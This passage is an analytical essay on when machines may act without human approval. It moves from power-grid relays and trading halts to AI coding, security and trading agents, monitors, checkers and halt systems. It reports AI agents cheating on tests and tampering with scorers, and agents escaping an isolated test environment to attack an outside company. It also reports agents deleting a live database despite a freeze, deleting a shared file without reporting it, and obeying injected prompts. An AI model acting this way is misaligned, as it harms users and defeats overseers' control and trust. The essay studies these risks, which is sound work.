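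In the West, people caused 57 percent of misoperations, through errors in settings, logic and design or mistakes left behind after a job, and failed components caused 32 percent. In the ReliabilityFirst region, equipment caused slightly more than people, 44 percent against 39 percent. All 104 western misoperations from settings, logic or design errors involved modern microprocessor relays. WECC suggests that engineers may be unfamiliar with how to configure new relays, and that utilities have lost experienced staff. Microprocessor relays are also now the most common kind, so their share is weak evidence that they are harder to set.

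Of those 104 misoperations, 95 were unnecessary trips and nine were slow or failed trips. WECC attributes the imbalance to engineers' general preference for dependability over security.

### Reviewing each operation

A faulty relay setting set off the blackout of November 1965, which cut power to about 30 million people. Utilities followed only voluntary reliability rules at the time and for decades afterward. Today a mandatory NERC standard, PRC-004, covers misoperations. Sticht (2021), in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS*, outlines the process, and the regional reports describe the reviews that follow:

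1. After a breaker operates, its owner works out whether the protection acted correctly.
2. If another company's equipment may be responsible, the owner must notify that company within 120 days. The other company then has at least 60 days to determine whether its equipment was the cause.
3. The company whose equipment caused the misoperation writes a plan to correct it and considers whether the same problem could exist at its other locations. Otherwise it must explain why it isn't taking corrective action.
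4. Owners send their data to NERC, and protection engineers from a regional committee review the misoperations every quarter and ask for corrections.

The search of other locations in step three is the most useful part for finding hidden failures. If an engineer has copied the same wrong setting into twenty relays, one misoperation can lead the company to find the other nineteen before a fault exposes them. Knight, by contrast, corrected only the system that had used test data.

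The review doesn't always find the cause. Of ReliabilityFirst's 133 misoperations in 2024, 15 had unknown causes. Sixteen occurred at just six facilities, two with four each and four with two each. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) attributes some repeat misoperations to pressure to restore equipment quickly, before anyone has investigated properly. It also reports that companies often don't correct their records after the committee comments on them.

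### Why the rates fell

ReliabilityFirst has improved most clearly. Its misoperation rate was above 11 percent from 2016 to 2019 and has since fallen to 7.22 percent, while the number of misoperations dropped from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. The organization believes its quarterly reviews, its work with power plant owners and some companies' own programs helped. It also suggests that companies have been replacing old protection designs. These explanations are plausible, but the data can't be used to separate their effects because the changes happened over the same years and no similar region went without them.

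The western improvement is more doubtful. The misoperation rate fell from 4.74 percent in 2023 to 4.55 percent in 2024, but WECC's counts by cause add up to 196 misoperations in 2023 and 214 in 2024. Those caused by incorrect settings rose from 55 to 88. The rate fell because the total number of operations grew faster than misoperations, from roughly 4,100 to 4,700.

This doesn't prove that western protection got worse either. More faults give relays more opportunities to trip unnecessarily, so some increase in the number of misoperations is natural. But a year with many lightning strikes can lower the misoperation rate just by adding faults that relays clear correctly. ReliabilityFirst finds that the rate tends to be higher in winter, when there are fewer operations.

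### What the rate leaves out

A relay that correctly stays closed during a fault on another line doesn't add to the number of operations, so the rate leaves out most of the times relays were right to do nothing. It therefore doesn't measure the probability that a relay will make a mistake in a disturbance.

The misoperation rate also gives every misoperation the same weight. In the last quarter of 2025, WECC rated the western grid's rate of 4.3 percent as favorable. But six of the 53 misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, more than in a typical quarter. These are more dangerous than most false trips because the fault continues until more distant relays clear it. In all of 2024, errors in settings, logic and design caused eight failures to trip or slow trips.

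NERC introduced an impact score in 2024 to address this. It runs from about 0.3 to 1 and depends on the voltage, the type of equipment, the cause and the kind of error. The worst case in the ReliabilityFirst region that year scored 0.94, after a mistake left behind by workers kept a generator connected during a fault. The score is an improvement, but it doesn't account for how stressed the grid was, so a false trip on a quiet night can score the same as one that nearly starts a cascade.

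Backup equipment can also keep defects out of the count. If one of two relays on a line has failed and the other trips on time, the utility records a correct operation because the protection as a whole worked, even though the line now depends on a single relay. WECC therefore recommends checking both sets of protection after every operation, even a successful one.

Above all, the misoperation rate can't count defects that nothing has exposed yet. If 1,000 relays have a wrong setting and an event exposes each one every 20 years on average, they cause about 50 misoperations a year. If instead 10,000 relays have a wrong setting that matters only once every 200 years, the average is the same, but a single unusual disturbance could trip thousands of them together. The wrong voltage settings at Spanish power plants were dangerous because the same rise in voltage could expose many of them within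 seconds.

Engineers can't inspect everything at once, so Wang and Thorp tried to work out where a hidden failure would do the most harm. They simulated 41,053 blackouts on a model of the New York grid, assuming every relay was equally prone to hidden failures. The relays on two lines near the Indian Point nuclear plant were about eight times as important as those on the next line in the ranking. The plant closed in 2021, so engineers would have to repeat the calculation before relying on it today.

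## How AI agents are allowed to act without approval

Developers of AI agents have begun to publish error rates too, mostly for coding agents, which read and edit a project's files and run commands on the user's computer. Most of these commands are harmless, but a wrong one can delete a company's database or publish its passwords. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default with an automated checker for individual and team subscribers.

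### Who decides on a command

Claude Code's permission modes differ in who approves a command and in what happens when nobody answers.

| Mode | Who decides | If the user is away |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The user | The agent waits |
| Approve listed actions | The user, in advance for listed commands and one at a time for the rest | Listed commands run, and the agent waits at any other |
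| Auto mode | A separate AI model that checks each risky command | Approved commands run, and the agent looks for another way around blocked ones |
| Bypass | Nobody | Every command runs |

The first mode is semi-automatic. A list of approved commands resembles a doctrine statement, and it can easily cover more than its author intended. For example, a rule that allows Python lets the agent run any program it can write in that language.

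Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how auto mode sorts actions:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules like the one for Python.
2. Edits inside the project's own folder also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control, which records every change.
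3. The checker examines everything else before it happens, including most commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. Vague permission doesn't count as approval. If a user writes "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), the checker should block a mass deletion on the shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

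### What users do with approval requests

Users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's requests in the March figures and 97 percent in those from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Many users also avoided requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking.

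Anthropic tested users' attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the checker blocked 937 (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a decline that fits the older research on vigilance.

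Combining the two checks would have helped only slightly. The checker missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's data is at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its checker works. Still, developers would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the checker. They may be that careful when a request is rare and important. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests for individual permissions.

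Developers remove approval for these agents because it interrupts people and keeps an agent from working alone for hours. A ship's gun is automated for a different reason, which is that a person may not respond in time. These agents have no such deadline, and if a user takes ten minutes to approve a command, the task usually just finishes ten minutes later. The benefit of removing approval is more output, and Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. The best safety argument for auto mode is that people were already approving almost everything.

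### How often the checker is wrong

The checker can make the same two kinds of error as a relay. It can miss a dangerous command or block a harmless one.

| What Anthropic tested | Sample | Published in 2026 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands from its own staff's sessions | 10,000 | March | Blocked 0.4% of harmless commands |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 52 | March | Missed 17% |
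| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | March | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | August | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had improved the checker | Three sets | August | Missed 7%, down from 12% |

The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from an agent's real mistakes, but it is the least certain. It represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

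The checker has a quick first stage, tuned to block uncertain cases, and a slower second stage that reconsiders only what the first has flagged. A command is therefore blocked only if both stages flag it, as when two relays must agree. The second stage reduces wrongly blocked commands from 8.5 to 0.4 percent but raises missed dangerous actions from 6.6 to 17 percent.

Anthropic accepts that adding the second stage lets more dangerous commands through, because the first stage alone would block too many harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. With both stages, the checker would block about eight of those and 40 harmless commands. With only the first stage, it would block about nine dangerous commands and 850 harmless ones, and users would probably switch it off.

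Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those with the riskiest work may have been the most likely to keep manual approval. An AI model also graded the harm.

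A further concern is that Anthropic's checker runs on one of its own models, as does the agent it checks, so the two may share blind spots. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this:

ρ = (checker's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes) / (checker's miss rate on mistakes from elsewhere)

If ρ is 1, the two fail independently, and if it is higher, they tend to fail together. Anthropic's March figures would give a ρ of about 3 (17/5.7). But the real mistakes were of a different kind from the artificial ones and may have been harder to recognize. A proper test would use similar mistakes from different models. A checker from another developer might help, though probably less than it would if its errors were independent. Ghanem cites an experiment in which combining five AI-written versions of a program by majority vote gave less than half the improvement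 expected from independent errors.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it repeated this in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends running the agent in an isolated environment, where a harmful command that auto mode misses can do less damage.

### Computer-security response

Defenders of a computer network can have little time to respond. An intruder can copy files while the analysts are asleep, and a flood of traffic can knock a website offline within seconds. As with missiles, the defender can't get the attacker to agree to slow down, and several attacks can arrive at once.

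Companies already sell agents that act without approval in such cases. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes one that went on general sale in July. The agent works to contain "identity threats", such as an intruder using a stolen password, in Microsoft and Google office accounts. Its authority is limited to this type of threat, and it acts without approval only when its confidence is high.

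How confident an agent should be before it acts without approval depends on the cost of each error. It should isolate a computer when the probability of an intruder, p, exceeds W/(W + M), where W is the cost of isolating the computer needlessly and M is the cost of leaving an intruder on it. To use invented figures, suppose isolating a laptop for an hour costs $200 in lost work, while leaving an intruder on it costs $20,000. The agent should then isolate the laptop if the chance of an intruder exceeds about 1 percent. For a server that takes customers' orders, isolation might cost $50,000 and an intrusion $100,000, which raises the threshold to about 33 percent, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of the two machines.

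### Approving reversible actions in advance

Ghanem proposes a general rule for decisions that can't wait for approval. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", which is a class of actions the machine may take by itself, and sets their limits. Every action in the envelope must be reversible within a time the organization can tolerate. Ghanem's examples are slowing down a burst of login attempts, diverting a flood of traffic and quarantining a computer that is sending out data. People review these actions afterwards. Any action outside the envelope needs approval first, and if it can't wait for approval, the machine may not take it.

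The last condition makes the proposal stricter than military practice. Firing an interceptor is irreversible and can't wait for approval, so a warship that followed this rule would have no automatic defense against missiles. The rule is easier to accept for an office network, because disconnecting a machine stops many attacks and someone can reconnect it later.

An incident from 2025 shows why it is better to limit agents to reversible actions than to rely on instructions. During a public trial of a coding platform, an agent deleted a company's live database even though the user had declared a freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a stored snapshot. The platform's developer then separated test data from live data, improved recovery and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

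It can be hard to tell from an action alone whether its effects are reversible. Reconnecting a quarantined computer takes a minute, but if the computer handled a hospital's drug orders, the missed doses may have done lasting harm. Many reversible actions can also add up to something that takes days to undo, as the power line trips of August 2003 did. An agent's permission to act without approval therefore needs to limit the number of actions as well as their type. For example, an agent limited to quarantining five machines an hour without approval can't shut down an entire company because of one faulty detection rule.

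Ghanem also considers how serious the consequences are, how urgent the action is, whether an independent tool can verify it, and whether an opponent could exploit it. In computer security, for example, an attacker who can make harmless machines look infected could use the automatic response to disconnect them. Ghanem presents the framework's central claims as hypotheses and describes a way to test them. Quarantining machines and limiting traffic are established techniques, but nobody has yet shown that choosing actions by these criteria leads to fewer serious mistakes.

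### Checking each action against legal authority

An agent's technical permissions may let it do things its owner has no legal right to let it do. For example, a purchasing agent with access to a company's payment system can sign a $50,000 contract even if the manager who set it up may commit only $10,000 on the company's behalf.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture to close this gap. The owner registers each agent and links it to an identified person or organization that is legally responsible for it. Contracts and other legal documents state the agent's authority in a form that software can evaluate, and the system checks each act against these documents and the applicable law when the act takes place. In the example, the system would refuse the contract because it exceeds the manager's limit. Withdrawing the authority works as a legal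 "kill switch", since every later act would fail the check.

Software can easily check a spending limit, but a person or an AI model would have to interpret a duty to buy only what is "reasonably necessary", and a model would make some errors. The check also would not prevent a harmful act that is within the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, so there is no evidence yet of how well the architecture works.

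### Trading agents

Investors also let AI agents trade for them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for such agents by September 2026. Most of the agents' decisions have no deadline. Agents built on language models are far too slow to compete for trades made in millionths of a second, and someone saving for retirement can wait until the evening to approve a purchase. Decisions become urgent when prices fall quickly and each minute of delay adds to the loss.

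The usual protection is a fixed rule, such as a limit on how much the agent may hold or a stop-loss, which sells a share once it falls to a set price. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven of the designs had published code, none of which enforced a stop-loss or a holding limit outside the model. Knight Capital's controls had a similar gap in 2012.

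Wang and Saxena then tested how much damage the gap could do. They gave three language models a position in a stock and showed them a false headline, and all three sold everything. In a simulated market with 400 agents that did the same, the headline caused a crash in every run because the agents' sales arrived almost together. Even without a false headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell turned a crash of 9.2 percent, about the size of the one in May 2010, into one of 17.3 percent. The price-band halt that US exchanges use never started in 300 runs with the headline. Automatic freezes and hard loss limits outside the model prevented both the headline crash and the extra fall in the other crash.

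This is good evidence that the fast protection should be separate from the model, since the results held in 15 variations of the simulation. It is much weaker evidence of how likely such a crash is, because the 400 simulated agents all reacted alike, while real agents differ in what they own, which news they receive and which model they use. The academic designs may also lack controls that commercial brokers add.

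### Agents in grid operation

For power grids, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, recommend excluding agents from protection and from the first automatic response to a change in frequency, both of which work in milliseconds to seconds. Engineers must be able to test such equipment fully before they install it, but an agent's behavior varies with what it has read, what it remembers and which tools it has. Zhang and colleagues see agents as useful for decisions over minutes to days, where human operators already combine weather forecasts, maintenance plans and market prices.

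The framework describes five arrangements, which differ in what the agent can affect before a person is involved.

| What the agent does | Timescale | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | Any | Read its findings | |
| Advises | Hours to days | Decide on every proposal | The next day's generation plan |
| Plans | Minutes to hours | Approve at set checkpoints | Revising generation during the day |
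| Operates equipment | Seconds to minutes | Set limits and step in if the agent exceeds them | Voltage control and energy storage |
| Makes commitments to other companies | The billing period | Audit afterwards | Combining many small power sources |

The last two arrangements are the hardest to defend. When an agent controls voltage within seconds, a supervisor may have no time to step in. In Spain in April 2025, the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first major trip, so only limits set beforehand would have had any effect. Commitments to other companies can't be withdrawn, yet people review them only after the agent has made them, which is the opposite of Ghanem's rule. Zhang and colleagues partly address this with a quota on commitments and a ledger that stops an agent from promising the same power twice.

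The framework also addresses an error that ordinary checks might miss. Suppose a power line is rated for 1,000 megawatts and every plan that meets demand would exceed that limit. An agent that sets up its own calculations could raise the limit to 1,050 and find a plan. That plan would pass a check against the revised limit, although nobody had authorized the overload. The framework therefore requires separate safety checks on the problem the agent sets itself and on its answer.

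Operators would set an agent's level of autonomy much as engineers set a protective relay, and reassess it whenever the agent's memory or tools change. Evidence for raising the level would have to come from rare conditions, because thousands of hours of normal operation reveal little about how the agent would act in an emergency. At the two highest levels, operators would regularly disconnect the agent and test whether the staff on duty could take over in time.

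All of this is still a proposal. The few existing prototypes control only simulated grids, and Zhang and colleagues offer their list of likely failures as predictions for others to test.

### Stopping an agent

Claude Code stops automatically after the checker has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The agent then needs a person's approval to continue, or, if it is running unattended, the program ends. This limits repeated attempts, but it can't prevent a dangerous action that the checker approves the first time.

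The developer OpenAI has described a central system for stopping research jobs, including those that train and test new models. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, states that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, they alert staff or pause the job themselves.
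2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks it as stopped.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers that run the model check whether it still has permission, and refuse.

The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because those computers store permissions temporarily instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI aims to make it immediate.

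Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models. The company has separate arrangements for stopping the services it sells to customers. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers can't get any output until it works again. This is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and money. The same default would be riskier for an agent partway through moving a hospital's records to a new system.

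OpenAI had reason to improve its procedures. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions a model that got around its restrictions and an alert that didn't lead to the expected stop. The halt is one of several safeguards, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides into three stages covering research, use by staff and public release. During research, the company trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)).

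In 35 seconds, an agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue seven, and one may be enough to cause harm. In a case that Anthropic reports from its own offices, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The checker flagged the commands before they ran, but a halt 35 seconds later would probably have come too late. Knight Capital's router, which wasn't an AI agent, made more than 50,000 trades and lost almost $6 million every 35 seconds on average.

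Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop the actions it has already started. If an agent has started a program that deletes files one by one, the program can keep running after the model stops. Someone has to stop the program separately or cut off its access to the files.

The 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop the job, and detecting the problem can take much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and stops a run if staff can't clear the alert in that time. If an alert takes the full 30 minutes, making the halt instant would shorten the total delay by only about 2 percent. Faster detection would save far more time, as would letting the monitors pause more jobs without waiting for staff. This would mean more false alarms, but a paused research job can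 usually resume.

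## Which lessons hold for AI agents

OpenAI's halt system and Anthropic's limit on blocked commands resemble the safeguards on relays and missile batteries, but the resemblance doesn't show that agents should have the same authority. The argument for giving it to them has four premises:

1. When a response deadline was shorter than the time a person needs to decide, it justified letting a machine act automatically.
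2. The harm stayed tolerable where the action was narrow, the trigger was measurable, engineers had tested the machine under the conditions of use, and people knew what would happen if they stopped it.
3. Some AI agents face deadlines that short.
4. People can specify and enforce the same limits for those agents.

If all four premises are true, people may give those agents the same kind of authority. Each is partly true, and the fourth is the most doubtful.

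### What the older systems support

A short deadline is necessary to justify automatic action, but it isn't sufficient. When there is no time to wait for approval, not acting is still an option. The choice depends on how likely the threat is and how much harm each kind of error would do. Automatic fire is easy to justify against a missile over open sea. It was much harder to justify for Patriot in 2003, when friendly flights outnumbered missiles by thousands to one.

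The premise about tolerable harm fits most of the record. A relay that clears a short circuit meets all four conditions. Knight Capital's router had no limit on its orders, ran code that nobody had retested and had no shutdown procedure. The Ohio relays of 2003 are a partial counterexample, because each took a narrow action on a measurable trigger and followed its settings, yet together they sped up a blackout. The premise therefore needs a further condition, that someone has tested or limited what many devices do at once.

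The older systems also got many of their limits only after accidents. Exchanges raised their thresholds after an unnecessary halt in 1997, and American utilities had to shorten the reach of some relays after the 2003 blackout. AI agents are at an earlier stage, so there has been less time for flaws to show up in limits that look adequate on paper.

### Whether agents face real deadlines

Ghanem measures time pressure by dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If an intruder will start copying files in five minutes and an analyst needs ten to check the alert, the ratio is 0.5 and approval would come too late. If a coding agent can wait an hour for a decision that takes its user a minute, the ratio is 60.

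The case for short deadlines is strongest in computer security, though only for some decisions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines dozens of claims that other researchers have made about conflict between hackers and defenders. One is that individual engagements happen at network speed, while whole operations and strategies unfold more slowly. Another is that attacks take time, which helps the defender. Both can be true of the same intrusion. Cutting off a machine that is sending out data may be urgent, but the company can take longer to decide whether to rebuild its network.

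Most other agents act quickly for reasons of convenience or competition. When one company lets its coding agents work without approval, its rivals have a reason to do the same. An exchange can slow down all its traders equally, but no comparable body sets the rules for every company that uses coding agents.

Another reason to remove approval, according to Ghanem, is that people who face too many requests stop examining them. The low refusal rate among Anthropic's testers supports this. But this argument is separate from the one about deadlines, and the problem has other solutions, such as asking only about actions that matter. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, people will catch more errors by auditing a sample of what a well-limited agent has done than by approving each action. Nobody has tested this directly.

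### Why agents are harder to limit

A relay can do little besides open its own breaker, whereas an agent that can run commands can do almost anything its computer allows. Even a permitted action can be wrong for reasons that a simple rule doesn't cover. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Because the agent's job was to delete files, a rule that simply allowed or forbade deletion would not have worked. The rule would have had to depend on who was using the file.

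Agents also read text that other people wrote, and may treat it as an instruction or as reliable information. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by hiding commands in a web page or document that the agent will read. In one set of tests that Faisal reports, such attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a success rate of 94.3 percent over 15 attempts, while Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Air defenses face a similar problem with chaff, but a malicious document can change an agent's task, while chaff can only give a Phalanx gun a false target.

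People fall for false text too. In 2000 a fake press release cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena gave the same release to three language models, and all three sold their entire holding. The models made the same mistake as many investors had, but thousands of accounts can use the same model and make that mistake within seconds.

Identical copies also provide much less checking than their number suggests. Wang and Saxena cite research in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has errors with the same correlation r, the average of n forecasts is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

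n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasts are worth 1.4 independent ones if the correlation between them is about 0.68. At that correlation, a thousand forecasts would be worth less than 1.5.

Copies that communicate can also pick up bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When the agents could see no earlier work by teammates, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

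This resembles a cascade on a power grid, except that it spreads through messages instead of voltage and current. It also continues after the original cause is gone, whereas a relay that trips in one cascade doesn't become more likely to trip in the next. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record.

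### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table combines the tracker's rates with others that Faisal reports.

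| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but neighboring models may not really differ. Claude Opus 5.5's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The rates also don't predict how often an agent will cheat at work, because the scenarios must offer a way to cheat in order to measure cheating, and many everyday tasks may not offer one. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

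Other testers have found the same behavior. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules.

A rate of 4 percent wouldn't by itself rule out letting an agent act automatically. Relays on the western American grid misoperated in 4.55 percent of operations in 2024, and utilities still rely on them. But a faulty relay doesn't interfere with its backup, whereas a cheating agent may tamper with the check meant to catch it. The failure and the loss of the safeguard then have a common cause, so multiplying their separate probabilities would make the system look much safer than it is.

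Written instructions reduce cheating but don't stop it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 computer-security tasks under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs. When the instructions listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more after a warning. Cheating also shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. An instruction to an agent is therefore closer to an order to a sailor, who can disobey it, than to a relay's setting, and it shouldn't count as an enforced limit.

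### Three replies to the objections

Ordinary software can enforce limits that the model can't override. A company could give a security agent only one function, which isolates a machine chosen from an approved list. A malicious document might then trick the agent into isolating the wrong machine, but it couldn't make the agent delete a database. The freezes and loss limits that worked in Wang and Saxena's simulated markets were of this kind. Ghanem considers such conventional tools independent of the model for the errors they cover, and says their weakness is "coverage, not independence". For example, a program can't determine whether a manager would have wanted a particular machine isolated, though it can easily count isolations.

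This reply works well for agents with a short list of actions. It works less well for a coding agent, which is useful largely because it can write and run new programs. The enforcing software also has to be out of the agent's reach, and placing it outside the model does not guarantee that. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped from an environment that engineers had set up to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring program.

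Defenders of automatic authority can also point out that people can undo many software actions, unlike a missile hit. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and sorts them by harm:

| Harm | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor, recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
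| Irreversible or critical | 121 | 3.4% |
| Not rated | 27 | 0.7% |

Most of the reported harm was therefore recoverable. But the reports are unverified posts, mainly from sites where programmers discuss their tools, and an AI model classified them. People may also be more likely to write about a deleted database than about a small annoyance. The figures also reflect the work agents do today, much of it on code that is backed up. Agents that send payments or run machinery would probably have a larger share of irreversible failures.

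The third reply is that engineers can test agents far more often than they can test missile batteries. In a public contest that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to break their rules, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. Patriot engaged only 11 targets during the 2003 invasion. Even if all 11 engagements had been correct, the true error rate could have been as high as 24 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). Engineers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, which is realistic for software but not for interceptors.

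Running more tests doesn't help, though, if they differ from real use, as short tests of the Patriot clock would have differed from its long periods of operation. Developers also replace models much faster than utilities replace relays. Gray Swan dates the models in its five newest reports to a nine-day span in November. Each new model needs new tests, and so does a change in its tools or instructions.

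### Researchers on the analogy

In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that past military software should be a "foundation" for understanding the risks of military AI, although AI will add new ones. He reasons that AI weapons will still be software that contractors write and soldiers use, so they can suffer from the same lack of contact between the two groups. This applies well to hidden defects like the one at Dhahran. It applies less well to agents that cheat, because none of the older programs looked for ways around its own limits.

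Some researchers believe that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems with little slack between one event and the next. An expert whom Ding quotes expects this problem to be "particularly acute" in military AI. Researchers who hold this view would treat the history of air defense as a reason to withhold authority from agents. Others point to the safety record of American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers as evidence that a careful organization can manage dangerous technology, and they would use the history of air defense as a guide to granting agents authority.

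Ghanem accepts automatic action under certain conditions. For example, an agent may isolate a working server without approval only if the server can be restored automatically and someone has tested the restoration. Ghanem limits the framework to software and says physical systems would need separate treatment, because their actions often can't be undone.

Zhang and colleagues offer the clearest rejection, arguing that agents should be kept out of grid protection. Their argument is persuasive, partly because relays are already faster and more predictable than an agent, which would add little.

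Wang and Saxena object only to relying on an old limit without changing it. In their simulated headline crash, the exchanges' existing halt never triggered, but limits on the agents worked.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument. An agent may act without approval if it faces a real deadline, can take only a few actions, all of which people have shown they can undo, and works under limits it can't change. Some security agents could meet these conditions. A general coding agent usually has no such deadline and far too many possible actions, so its autonomy needs a different justification, such as evidence that an automated checker catches more mistakes than its user would.

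### Putting numbers on oversight

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula for how much harm a given level of automation can be expected to cause:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × S

P(F) is the probability that the system makes an error. P(H | F, A) is the probability that an error leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. S is the average size of the harm. If an agent makes an error in 1 percent of decisions, half of those errors cause harm, and the average harm is $10,000, the expected loss is $50 per decision. Halving any of the three halves the loss, so a company can compare the price of a better model with the price of a better way to stop it.

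The best level of automation minimizes the total cost of the system, the people who oversee it and the expected harm. At that level, a little more automation would save exactly as much as it would add in expected harm. More frequent errors or more expensive harm lower the best level.

The formula helps separate safeguards that prevent errors from those that contain them, but its assumptions often don't hold for the older systems. One is that harm occurs only when the system fails. In 2003, the Ohio relays operated as their owners had set them, so the formula applies there only if wrong settings count as failures. Another is that more automation doesn't change how often errors occur. The formula also covers only one decision at a time, which leaves out cascades.

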